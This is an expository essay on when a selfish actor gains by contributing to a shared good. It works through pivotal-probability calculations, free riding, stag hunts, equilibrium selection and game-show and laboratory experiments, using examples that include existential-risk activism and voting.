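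Knowing how likely others are to contribute makes a bigger difference to the estimate as the group grows. Suppose there are a million other people, and success requires her contribution and those of half the others. If she knows that each of them will contribute with probability 0.5, the probability that she is pivotal is about 0.0008. If she knows that each will contribute with probability 0.49, it is about one in 10⁹⁰. If she has no idea how likely they are to contribute, it is about one in a million. Real people respond to the same news and to one another, so their choices are not independent, and an outsider can rarely predict the total as precisely as the first two calculations assume. When she cannot predict a large group's total well, roughly one divided by the number of people is often a more sensible starting point than those calculations.

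### A thousand activists

One participant in the LessWrong discussion supposes that 1,000 activists can together raise the probability of a good future from 0.1 to 0.2, and that the reader is an average member of the group. The participant divides the gain of 0.1 by 10,000 and concludes that the reader's contribution is worth 10⁻⁵ times the difference between living in a good future and living until a disaster. The participant doubts that anybody values that difference at 100,000 times what is at stake in ordinary choices, such as whether to spend money on a nice house. The movement must therefore rely on people who put others before themselves, unless someone arranges rewards or punishments.

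The comment's division is wrong. With 1,000 activists, the average effect is 0.1/1,000, or 10⁻⁴, so a good future has to be worth more than 10,000 times what the activist gives up. That ratio is still very high, but it is a tenth of the one in the comment.

Bostrom's life expectancy figures give a rough idea of whether anyone could reach it. If success would extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and she values every year equally, then G is 1,360 years. A 10⁻⁴ chance of that is worth about 50 days of life, compared with 5 days on the comment's figure. Now suppose that becoming an activist means a lower salary and a smaller house, which make each of her remaining 40 years 5% less enjoyable. She gives up the equivalent of two years, so G is 680 times w, well short of the 10,000 she needs. If the average activist gave up only one month in total, joining would be worthwhile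 by the same calculation.

So the comment's conclusion survives for sacrifices on the scale it had in mind, but not for small ones. It is also less discouraging than it sounds, because w may be small or even negative. The same participant observes that risk reducers make good friends and provide motivation, and considers the work a personal gain as things stood. On that view, people join for the company, and G hardly enters into it. (The discussion also raises the possibility of rewarding contributors after a good outcome, which would turn part of the shared outcome into a private one.)

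A more basic problem is that the calculation uses an average effect, but the test requires a marginal one. If the project needs all 1,000 activists, the group loses the whole gain of 0.1 when any one of them leaves, so Δp is 0.1 for each. If 500 would have been enough, Δp is zero for each. The average is 10⁻⁴ in both cases. When all 1,000 are necessary, their marginal effects add up to 100. The sum can exceed 1 without contradiction because it is not itself a probability, since each marginal effect assumes that the other 999 activists stay.

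Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example of the error. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to raise the lift that will save them. If you help, your share of the credit is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people on your own elsewhere. You should go elsewhere, because the miners will be saved either way. Parfit was writing about how to do the most good, but a selfish actor who counts a share of the total makes the same mistake.

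The post that opens the LessWrong discussion asks the right question here: how much less would the next person accomplish, who would get the job if you didn't take it? If a replacement would do 90% as well, an activist whose work is worth 10⁻⁴ has a marginal effect of only 10⁻⁵, the figure in the comment. (This ignores whatever the replacement does instead.)

Some people can also affect the outcome far more than the average member. Another participant in the discussion imagines the only person in the world at all likely to donate $1 billion to preventing existential catastrophe, when the donation would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century from 1% to 60%. With these hypothetical numbers, Δp would be 0.59, and even a selfish donor should give the money if survival was worth more to them than 1.7 times what else the money could buy.

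### Large groups and large actors

Olson's explanation of why large groups fail to act together depends on the same quantity. A member's contribution may add a good deal to the total, but the member receives only a small part of what it adds. The sociologist Vilfredo Pareto made the same argument about restraint in 1916. He wrote that if everyone but one person refrains from a harmful practice, the community loses very little, and that person gains far more than he loses as a member of the community.

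An actor's incentive to contribute depends on its share of the benefit as well as on the size of the group. Suppose that a lighthouse costs 100 and would save ten shipping companies a total of 300. If the companies are the same size, each would save 30, and none has reason to build it alone. If one company owns half the ships, it would save 150 of the same 300. When it is sure that nobody else will build the lighthouse, Δp is 1, G is 150 and w is 100, so it should pay the full cost, even though the others would benefit too.

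Even the large company does better to wait if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the others will build the lighthouse without it, because Δp is then below 2/3 and the expected benefit of building is below 100.

Even if no member would gain by contributing alone, a subgroup might gain by contributing together, with no help from anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a subgroup often exists and may be much smaller than the whole group. In the earlier group of 10,000, each contribution costs 1 and adds 0.1 to every member's expected benefit. If only eleven members contribute, each of them receives 1.1, slightly more than they give up. But each of the eleven would still save 1 and lose only 0.1 by dropping out, so the subgroup has its own free rider problem. Withholding the good would also be a poor way to punish the other 9,989, because the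 eleven would have to give it up too.

Olson therefore argued that in a democracy, a tightly organised minority will tend to prevail over a much larger but loosely connected majority. The majority may have far more at stake in total, but that total doesn't motivate any individual member to act.

### Contributions that seem too small to count

Some philosophers have resisted the idea that a very small contribution gives its maker no reason to act. In *Free Riding*, Tuck examines the modern doctrine that it is rational to withhold a negligible contribution and enjoy the result anyway, and compares it with the *sorites*, an ancient paradox about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but if we remove enough grains one at a time, no heap remains. Similarly, if leaving out one contribution never matters, the project should still succeed after we have left them all out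 one by one. It won't, so at least one of the steps must have mattered.

This shows that contributions cannot all be "negligible" in the sense of having no effect at all, but not that any of them is worth its cost. In the group of 10,000, each contribution adds a definite 0.1 to its maker's benefit but costs 1, so the free rider can accept everything Tuck says about heaps and still decline to contribute.

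Tuck treats thresholds such as elections separately from free riding proper, and argues that a vote can help bring about a victory even if the candidate would have won without it. If she needed 51 votes and 60 people voted for her, any 51 of them were enough, and each voter can reasonably claim to have been among those who elected her. This may be a good account of causing something together with others, but a purely selfish actor wants the shared outcome and does not care about having helped cause it. Someone who values having a part in the victory for its own sake has a different private prize, and therefore a lower w.

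Parfit considered effects too small for anyone to notice. In his example, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and as many other people each have a pint of water. If they pour their water into a cart that shares it equally among the men, each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop. No man could tell whether he had received that drop, but together the pints relieve a great deal of suffering. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to ignore an effect just because nobody can perceive it.

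Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that such cases have thresholds, but we don't know where they are. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold should therefore expect her purchase to lead to one additional chicken (1/25 × 25). The expected marginal effect equals the average effect, so the activists' calculation would be sound.

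In a 2019 paper on what he calls the inefficacy objection, Mark Budolfson replied that real supply chains contain a lot of slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and wholesalers absorb small changes in demand, so the chance that one purchase alters production may be far lower than Kagan assumes. People may also know enough about the market to be fairly sure that they are far from a threshold.

Kagan's sum suits an actor who doesn't know how far away the threshold is, while Budolfson's reply suits one who has good evidence that it is distant. In the calculation for 101 people, someone with no idea how many others will contribute has a 1/101 chance of being pivotal, which equals the average effect, as Kagan would expect. Someone who knows that only about 20 of the others will contribute has a chance of 2 in 100 billion. The activists' average of 10⁻⁴ is therefore a reasonable guess for a person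 who knows nothing about how close the movement is to the threshold, but better information should replace it.

Even if Kagan is right, his reply helps the argument about selfish actors only a little. His customer multiplies a small chance by the number of chickens her choice might affect, while a selfish actor multiplies it only by the benefit to itself.

### Why a larger group helps the altruist but not the selfish actor

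One vote almost never decides a large election, so economists have long wondered why people bother to vote. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue that voting can be rational for people who care at least a little about their fellow citizens, but is not worthwhile for people who care only about themselves.

The altruist multiplies the probability that one vote is decisive by the total benefit to society if the better candidate wins. In a reasonably close election, that probability is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. The benefit is proportional to the number of people, so the size of the electorate cancels out.

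Suppose that the better candidate would make each citizen $100 better off, and that the chance of a decisive vote is ten divided by the population:

| | Town of 10,000 | Country of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one vote decides | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected benefit to the voter | 10 cents | 0.001 cents |
| Expected benefit to everyone | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The bottom row can matter even to a voter who cares only a little about strangers. If she values a dollar for a stranger as much as one cent for herself, her vote is worth about $10 to her in either place, which may be enough to justify the time it takes. A selfish voter's benefit falls by a factor of 10,000 when the electorate grows by the same factor, because a larger electorate lowers Δp without increasing G for her.

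In *The Paradox of Voting*, Steelman takes the opposite view of the moral question, writing that a vote almost certainly affects nobody's well-being and that an hour of volunteering would almost certainly do more good. He is right about the likelihood, since in the country of 100 million a vote fails to change the result 9,999,999 times in ten million. But the altruist's $1,000 already accounts for that, so the small chance alone does not refute the case for voting. Steelman's argument is stronger if the election isn't close. When polls leave little doubt that one side will win by twenty points, the chance of a decisive vote is far smaller than ten divided by the population, and the expected benefit of voting falls sharply for both the altruist and the selfish voter.

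People who write about existential risk often count the benefits to everyone, as an altruist would. Bostrom, for example, has calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives, because so many people could live in the future. A selfish person gets almost none of that benefit. For someone who would gain 1,360 years of life, the same reduction is worth about seven minutes. An argument that is overwhelming for an impartial donor may not give a selfish one a reason to contribute.

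### Tiny probabilities and vast payoffs

For any marginal effect above zero, however small, some payoff is large enough to satisfy the inequality, so it might seem that a selfish actor could always escape this conclusion by imagining a larger G. Philosophers call this worry *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of receiving it appears to be worth more than the money. If the test implies that you should hand over the wallet, either the test is flawed or you have misused it.

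Nick Szabo has written about "Pascal's scams", in which vast stakes distract people from how little evidence there is. A commenter in *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a LessWrong thread about his warning, objected that enormous consequences do not imply that anyone's chance of influencing them is extremely small. The commenter is right, since two governments negotiating over a dangerous technology may each have a very large effect on an outcome that matters to billions. But enormous consequences do not make that chance larger either, so the actor has to estimate Δp from evidence about the situation and not from the size of G.

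One possible remedy is to treat all probabilities below some level as zero. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it can also lead members of a group to ignore small effects that add up. If the cut-off were one in 1,000, each of the thousand activists would treat their one-in-10,000 effect as zero, although together they would double the chance of a good future.

A selfish actor often doesn't need such a rule, because its G has a ceiling. The activist who stands to gain 1,360 years and would give up two has a ratio of 680, so she should refuse if her marginal effect is below about one in 700. The trillions of people who might live later can't raise that ratio, because she doesn't count them. The mugging is a problem for a selfish actor only if its wants have no limit and it believes the shared outcome could satisfy them without limit. Someone who expects to live forever and values each additional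 century as much as the last might be in that position.

Very small estimates are also suspect because an effort to help may do harm. One question in the opening post of the LessWrong discussion is how likely efforts to avoid certain risks are to increase them. For instance, publicity about a dangerous technology might attract people who want to build it. Δp is the net effect, so if an activist has a 10 in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster and a 9 in 100,000 chance of causing one, her Δp is only 1 in 100,000. A slight error in either figure could make it negative, and a larger G would then give her a stronger reason not to act.

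Errors in the other direction can matter just as much. The figure of 2 in 100 billion for the threshold case assumes the actor is certain that each of the other 100 people will contribute with probability 0.2. Suppose instead that she is 99% sure of this but thinks there is a 1% chance that the probability is 0.5. Her chance of being pivotal is then 0.01 × 0.08, or about 0.0008, roughly 50 million times higher. The ratio of G to w that she needs falls from 62 billion to about 1,260.

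## Allowing for what the others will do

So far the calculation has represented the other people only by a probability, q. But they are making decisions too, and each may hold back because they expect others to. Hume's two neighbours might both want the meadow drained and be willing to dig, yet stay at home because neither expects the other to turn up. An actor therefore needs to know its best reply to each choice the others might make, and how confident it has to be about what they will choose.

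### Which game is it?

With two players, the test needs two comparisons. If the other player is going to cooperate, the choice is between R and T. If the other is going to compete, the choice is between S and P. The answers distinguish four games:

| | P above S | S above P |
|---|---|---|
| **T above R** | Prisoner's dilemma: compete whatever the other does | Chicken: do the opposite of what the other does |
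| **R above T** | Stag hunt: do the same as the other | No conflict: cooperate whatever the other does |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other. Each hopes the other will swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. The top left-hand game is a dilemma only if R is also above P, since otherwise both competing would be no worse for the players than both cooperating. Ties make little difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if T is above R but P only equals S, competing is never worse than cooperating and is sometimes better, so the dilemma survives.

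When people call a shared gain vast, they usually mean that R is far above P. Neither comparison in the table involves that gap. In a prisoner's dilemma where R is 100, T is 101, P is 1 and S is 0, competing gives 101 instead of 100 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a competitor. Competing is better by 1 either way. If R rises to 1,000,000 and T to 1,000,001, mutual cooperation is worth a million times as much as mutual competition, but competing is still better by 1.

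The reason is that each player's 100, or million, comes entirely from the other's cooperation. Δp is therefore zero in the test, even though G is enormous.

The payoff from mutual competition can matter as much as the payoff from mutual cooperation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2024) describes a game he calls "Prisoner's Delight", where R is 3, T is 2, S is 1 and P is 0. Cooperating is best whatever the other player does. If P rises from 0 to 2 while R and T stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, because a player who expects the other to compete now does better by competing too.

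### How sure must an actor be?

Now take a stag hunt in which R is 100, T and P are both 1, and S is 0. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 100q on average and competing is worth 1, so cooperating is better once q is above 1%. The original argument holds in this game because the shared gain is large enough to make cooperating the better choice for a selfish player even when the other player is unlikely to cooperate.

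The general rule for a stag hunt is to cooperate if

**q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).**

The numerator is what a player loses by cooperating alone, and R − T is what it gains by matching a cooperator. If S is −1,000 instead of 0, the required chance rises to 1,001/1,100, or 91%. Mutual cooperation is still worth a hundred times as much as mutual competition, but a player who is 90% sure its partner will cooperate should compete, because the expected loss from cooperating alone outweighs the expected gain from matching a cooperator.

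This also shows that w need not be fixed. Competing gains 1 if the other player cooperates and saves 1,001 if the other player competes. When q is 91%, competing gains or saves an average of 91, which equals the value of a 91% chance of the 100.

A larger R lowers the threshold if nothing else changes. With R at 1,000,000 and S still at −1,000, the player needs to be only about 0.1% sure. But if S also falls to −10,000,000, the threshold is back at 91%. In many real cases, R and the size of the possible loss grow together. The more destructive its weapons are, the more a state gains from mutual disarmament, and the more it may lose by disarming alone.

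Things get harder when there are many players and all of them must cooperate. Return to the stag hunt with a safe payoff of 1 and nothing for failed cooperation. With n players, an actor should cooperate only if the chance that all n − 1 others do so is above 1%. If they choose independently and each cooperates with probability r, this means that rⁿ⁻¹ must be above 0.01. The table gives the reliability each of the others needs, and shows what happens if the shared payoff is a hundred times as large:

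| Number of players | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% |
| 100 | 95% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.1% |

The larger payoff makes trust almost unnecessary between two players, but with a hundred players it lowers the level of trust required by only four percentage points. Hume was right to think that a thousand owners would find it very hard to drain the meadow, even if none of them were tempted to leave the work to the rest.

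All of these figures assume that the others choose independently. If the others will all follow one leader's choice, a 1% chance that the leader cooperates is enough in a group of any size.

### Rousseau's hunters

Game theorists call the difficulty in a stag hunt an assurance problem because each player would cooperate if it were sure the others would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player would defect even with that assurance.

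Rousseau's own hunters had a different problem. Each understood that he had to stay at his post for the group to catch the deer, but if a hare passed within reach, he chased it without scruple. Rousseau thought foresight meant nothing to these early people, who did not even think about the next day. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) admit that game theorists credit the players with far more rationality than he did. Their result is more troubling than his because it implies that intelligent hunters who plan ahead may also end up hunting hares.

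Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses the payoffs from the earlier table, with 4 for a shared stag, 3 for hares and 0 for hunting the stag alone. A pessimist would hunt hares. So would someone who thought his partner equally likely to do either, because he would expect only 2 from the stag. The stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks his partner is more than 75% likely to join him, which takes a good deal of trust. Skyrms finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort, and in political reform. People who would all prefer a new arrangement may stay with the old one because working for the change carries a risk that leaving things alone doesn't.

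For a group of hare hunters to become stag hunters, each would have to change his beliefs about the others, and Skyrms complains that conventional game theory doesn't explain how that happens. He instead studies large populations in which people meet at random and the more successful strategy spreads. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) explains that stag hunting takes over if more than 75% of the population already hunts stag, and hare hunting takes over if fewer do. Occasional mistakes and experiments can push the population across this threshold in either direction. But only a quarter of the stag hunters have to switch to tip the population into hare hunting, whereas three quarters of the hare hunters have to switch to tip it back, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time hunting hares.

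The same reasoning favors cooperation when the shared payoff is large and an actor loses little by cooperating alone. In the game with a 1% threshold, a few actors who tried cooperating could lead a population of competitors to cooperate, and nearly everyone would have to make a mistake at once for the population to go back to competing.

The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Skyrms reports Glenn Ellison's finding that players arranged in a circle, who deal only with their neighbours, still spend most of their time hunting hares and settle into doing so sooner. If everyone deals with one central figure who rarely changes his mind, the group spends about half its time hunting stag and half hunting hares. In the most hopeful model, people learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters come to prefer hunting with each other and do well, and if the rest occasionally copy whoever is doing best, they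 gradually become stag hunters too. This works only if people change partners much faster than they change strategies.

A selfish actor that can choose its partners should therefore judge their reliability, which may be well above average. Choosing partners helps traders and hunters, but it helps less when the shared outcome depends on everyone, as with a disease that any one country can bring back.

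### The best equilibrium or the safest

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave two criteria a player can use to predict which of two equilibria will occur. One is payoff dominance. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* over another if every player gets more in it. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is always the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

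*Risk dominance* compares equilibria by how much players would lose if they guessed wrong about each other. In a two-player game, we multiply together what each player would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In Skyrms's version, a hunter who alone switches from stag to hares loses 1 (4 − 3), and one who alone switches from hares to stag loses 3 (3 − 0). The products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, so hunting hares is risk dominant, although both hunters would prefer the stag.

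When the players' positions are identical, mutual cooperation is risk dominant if the belief threshold is below 50%. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare accordingly describe risk dominance as roughly the best reply for someone with a uniform belief about the other player. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 1%, cooperating is risk dominant by a wide margin, with a product of 9,801 against 1 for competing. If S is −1,000, the product for competing rises to 1,002,001, and competing becomes risk dominant.

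Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they knew the justification was questionable, as van Damme and Carlsson note. The usual defence, which draws on an idea of Thomas Schelling's, is that two players who could talk would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium and that, since both know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the theory is meant to explain what individuals do. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90% confident that the other person will too. They think many people would hesitate even after talking with the other person.

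Players sometimes have good reason to hesitate. In a variant that Skyrms mentions, a hare hunter does slightly better if his partner goes after the stag, because he then has the hares to himself. This gives him a motive to promise to hunt the stag whatever he intends to do, so his partner learns very little from the promise.

### A little doubt about the payoffs

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found a way to derive the choice between these criteria. They studied *global games*, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error. They showed that in games with two players and two choices, as the error shrinks towards zero, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

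Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 1, hunting it alone is worth 0, and hares are worth x. Two hunters look around the forest, and each forms an estimate of x that may be slightly too high or too low. Before they looked, they thought every value in a wide range equally likely, including some above 1 and some below 0. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 goes after hares whatever his partner does, because he thinks hares are worth more than the stag.
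2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 1 thinks his partner's estimate is as likely to be above 1 as below it. There is therefore at least a 50% chance that his partner will hunt hares, so the stag is worth at most 0.5 to him. He hunts hares too, and he would do the same if his estimate were a little lower.
3. The cut-off has now fallen below 1, but the hunter at the new cut-off can reason in the same way. He still gives his partner at most a 50% chance of hunting the stag. The cut-off keeps falling until it reaches 0.5, where hares are worth no more than a 50% chance of the stag.
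4. The same argument works upwards from 0. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts the stag whatever happens, which reassures a partner whose estimate is slightly higher, and so on up to 0.5.

So however small the errors are, each hunter goes after the stag if his estimate is below 0.5 and after hares if it is above. Even if both hunters are almost certain that x is about 0.6 and that they would do better if both hunted the stag, neither goes after it. Each worries that his partner may worry about him, and so on, back to a hunter who thinks hares are worth more than the stag.

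For Skyrms's hunters, x is 0.75 (3 out of 4), so uncertainty leads them to make the cautious choice and hunt hares. But in the stag hunt with a threshold of 1%, x is 0.01, so uncertainty leads the players to cooperate. If we rescale the version with S at −1,000 so that R is 1 and S is 0, x becomes 0.91 and the players compete.

Van Damme and Carlsson extended the method to more players under the narrower assumption that everyone's errors are independent and have the same distribution. A player at the cut-off then thinks the number of others who will cooperate is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. If all n players must cooperate, the chance that the other n − 1 do so is 1/n, so the shared payoff has to be more than n times the safe one for players to cooperate. Somebody with no idea what the others will do has the same 1/n chance of being pivotal.

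Other theories give the same answer for two players but very different answers for more. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their method with three others, including Harsanyi and Selten's. When everyone must cooperate and failed cooperation pays nothing, the shared payoff must be at least this many times the safe one for each theory to select cooperation:

| What players assume about the others | 2 players | 10 players | 100 players |
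|---|---|---|---|
| They all act as one (Güth) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each independently cooperates with a probability that rises with the shared payoff (Harsanyi and Selten) | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Every number of cooperators is equally likely (van Damme and Carlsson) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Each independently tosses a coin (Güth and Kalkofen) | 2 | 512 | 6 × 10²⁹ |

The spread in the last column depends on how correlated players expect the others' choices to be and how likely they think each of the others is to cooperate. Harsanyi and Selten's rule and Güth and Kalkofen's both treat the others' choices as independent. But when the shared payoff is 30 times the safe one, Harsanyi and Selten's rule makes each of the others about 97% likely to cooperate, while Güth and Kalkofen's keeps the chance at 50%. A hundred actors who watch the same news and expect one another to react alike could cooperate for a modest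 shared payoff, but no payoff available on Earth would be enough if each thought the others were independently 50% likely to cooperate.

The result also depends on what the hunters are unsure about. The argument from noisy estimates relies on all the hunters estimating the same x. Suppose instead that each hunter independently has a small chance of finding a hare worth more to him than the stag. Van Damme and Carlsson show that mutual cooperation can then remain an equilibrium even when the payoff from giving up the hunt is high, provided such hares are rare enough for the size of the group. If giving up is ordinarily worth 0.75, cooperation between two hunters can withstand a 25% chance that each finds a tempting hare, but among a hundred hunters it can withstand only about 0.3%. Mutual competition also remains an equilibrium, so this model does not predict which will occur. Van Damme and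 Carlsson think the choice between the two models depends on the context.

### Do large stakes turn a dilemma into a stag hunt?

None of this would matter if the real situation were a prisoner's dilemma, and many writers have thought that public goods nearly always are. Russell Hardin argued in 1971 that Olson's problem of collective action was a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The philosopher Jean Hampton challenged this in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods* (2008, first published in 1987), arguing that producing a collective good can involve several different problems.

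People produce a *step good*, such as a bridge, all at once or not at all. According to Hampton, producing one is often a *battle of the sexes*, a game in which the players would rather coordinate than fail to, but disagree about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hobbes's problem of choosing a ruler, where everyone prefers having some ruler to civil war, but different rulers suit different people. With a bridge, everybody wants some group to build it but would rather not be in that group. But once exactly enough people have agreed to build it, none of them gains by dropping out, because the bridge would fail. Hampton concluded that people can reach a good outcome more easily here than in a prisoner's dilemma.

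Sollars (2003) objects that Hampton never gives a condition that clearly separates her examples from chicken, so she has not shown that free riding is less tempting. The objection has some force. Suppose a bridge costs 60 and is worth 100 to each of two villages. A village that builds it alone gains 40, while the other gains 100. If both are willing to build, they split the cost and each gains 70. This game is chicken, and a village that is building alone wishes the other would help. If two crews would instead get in each other's way and ruin the bridge, the game is a battle of the sexes, and the village that is building wants the other to stay at home. In both games, each village would like the other to pay. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, therefore counts a battle of the sexes as a collective action problem and not as a coordination problem.

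A more general reply, that any private advantage from defecting restores the dilemma, is right only if "advantage" means that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating. The two main examples in this section, the dilemma with payoffs of 100, 101, 1 and 0 and the stag hunt with payoffs of 100, 1, 1 and 0, both have a private prize of 1 and differ only in T. A player who defects against a cooperator keeps the shared 100 in the dilemma but loses it in the stag hunt. If the shared outcome survived a defection with probability s, T would be 100s + 1, which is above R only if s is above 99%, so the prize restores the dilemma only if an actor can take it with almost no risk to the shared outcome.

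Larger stakes can therefore change the game, but only if the actor's choice affects the outcome. How they change it depends on how contributions combine. For two actors, with failure certain if neither contributes:

| Chance of the shared outcome | G = 1.2w | G = 3w | G = 1,000w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with one contributor, 100% with two | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 30% with one, 100% with two | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Cooperating always best |
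| 50% with one, 100% with two | Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperating always best | Cooperating always best |
| 100% with one or two | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken |

Raising the stakes turns a dilemma into a stag hunt only in the second row, where a contribution does more good if the other actor also contributes. That condition is plausible for a team or an alliance, but less so for goods whose first units matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Brennan and Brooks that each extra contribution to such a good is worth less than the one before, so the incentive to defect grows as more people cooperate.

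In large groups, an actor may also be unable to find the equilibrium Hampton relies on. In the encyclopedia's example, a proposal has 25 supporters and needs 13 of them to vote for it. In one equilibrium exactly 13 vote, and in the other nobody does. If supporters know one another well, they may get exactly 13 to vote. If they have little idea who will vote, the chance of being the thirteenth voter may be too small to justify the trouble. Each supporter then does best by staying home, and the step good becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

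Excluding free riders would change this. Van Damme and Carlsson observe that a public good with a threshold becomes a stag hunt if non-contributors can be shut out and contributions are not refunded. If 51 of 101 people must contribute, consider one who thinks every number of other contributors is equally likely. When free riders enjoy the good, her contribution makes the difference with the probability of 1/101 calculated earlier, so G must be more than 101 times w. When free riders get nothing, she gains by contributing whenever at least 50 others do, so G has to be only about twice w. But this works only where exclusion is possible, and nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate or a world without smallpox.

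## Checking the reasoning against experiments

Researchers have been paying people to play small versions of these games since the 1950s, so we can compare how people play with how the inequality implies they should. But not every way of raising the stakes tests the argument.

Suppose an experimenter multiplies all four payoffs by ten in a prisoner's dilemma where R is $3, T is $7, P is $2 and S is $1. Competing against a cooperator now gains a player $40 instead of $4, and mutual cooperation is worth $10 more than mutual competition instead of $1. Because all the payoffs grow by the same factor, G/w and Δp don't change, and a selfish player with linear utility has no reason to choose differently.

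The experimenter could instead raise R to $6 and leave T at $7. Mutual cooperation then pays twice as much, and a player gives up only $1 by not exploiting a cooperator. In a game with many players, the experimenter could also raise the amount each contribution returns to the person who makes it, which is Δp × G in the test. Either change brings Δp × G closer to w and so tests the argument, which multiplying every payoff does not do.

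### Multiplying every payoff

The best evidence on large sums comes from *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009. At the end of each episode, two contestants who had never met before the show each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they took half each. If only one stole, that person took everything. If both stole, neither got anything. They could talk before choosing, but their promises were not binding.

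In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied the choices of 574 finalists in 287 game show episodes. The jackpots ranged from less than £3 to £100,150 and averaged £13,416. About a fifth of the contestants were playing for more than the median British annual salary. Overall, 53% chose to split, with the rate falling from 73% for jackpots below £500 to about 45% for larger sums. Above roughly £1,500, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the rate stayed flat.

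Their explanation for the high cooperation rate at the smallest stakes is what they call "big peanuts". A few hundred pounds would be a lot of money in most experiments, but it looked trivial on a show where the jackpot might have been £50,000. Contestants may have decided that for so little they might as well look generous on television. Their choices also depended on how large the jackpot could have been, which supports this explanation. In the earliest episodes, when few contestants had seen the show and learned what a normal jackpot was, doubling the largest possible jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points. In the second half of the run, the effect was no longer significant.

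These results are not evidence for or against the argument about selfish actors. Whatever the size of the jackpot, stealing from a splitter doubles a contestant's winnings and stealing from a stealer makes no difference to them, so a contestant who cares only about the money can never gain by splitting. The size of the jackpot also doesn't matter to a contestant who values the opponent's money at a fixed fraction of her own. If she thinks the opponent has a 53% chance of splitting, she should split as long as she values a pound for the opponent at more than 36p of her own, however large the jackpot. This fits the flat part of the results. Explaining the fall at the lower end requires a motive that does not grow with the jackpot, such as concern about looking greedy.

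Results from other shows support the same conclusion. *Coöperatie in spelshows*, a chapter in Dutch by van den Assem and van Dolder, compares five studies of American, Dutch and British programmes that used the same final game. The British jackpots were more than seven times as large as the American ones, yet the cooperation rate in all five studies was between 43% and 53%.

On *Golden Balls*, contestants who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so, and no other clue predicted their choices as well. If every contestant were selfish, a promise ought to be worthless as a clue, because a selfish player has every reason to promise to split and then steal. Contestants who had heard a promise from their opponent were, if anything, slightly less likely to split. That is consistent with selfish reasoning, because stealing wins money only if the opponent splits.

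### A larger reward for cooperating

The payoffs of $3, $7, $2 and $1 come from an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had 348 people each play the game once with an anonymous partner. R was $3, $4, $5 or $6 in different sessions, and the other payoffs stayed the same. After choosing, the players guessed how many people in their session had cooperated, and earned $3 if they were within five percentage points.

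| R | Cost of cooperating with a cooperator | Players who cooperated | Players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 23% | 32% |
| $4 | $3 | 34% | 43% |
| $5 | $2 | 51% | 48% |
| $6 | $1 | 60% | 58% |

Cooperation rose by 37 percentage points, although competing remained dominant throughout and purely selfish players would never have cooperated. Even with R at $6, a player who cooperated gave up $1 whatever the partner did.

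Mild concern for the partner can explain much of the rise in cooperation. When R is $3, a player must value a dollar for the partner at more than $2 of their own to prefer cooperating with a cooperator. When R is $6, they need only value it at more than 20 cents. Few people care about strangers twice as much as about themselves, but many might care a fifth as much. So a bigger shared payoff can lead mostly selfish people to cooperate, even when it would have no effect on an entirely selfish person.

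The players also expected others to cooperate more as R rose. Charness and colleagues asked a separate group, who had only read the instructions, to guess how many people had cooperated, and their average guess rose from 46% to 63%. So players weren't merely choosing first and then assuming that everyone else was like them. This did happen to some extent, since cooperators guessed higher than non-cooperators in every version of the game. In a stag hunt, such a shift in expectations could be enough to make a selfish player cooperate.

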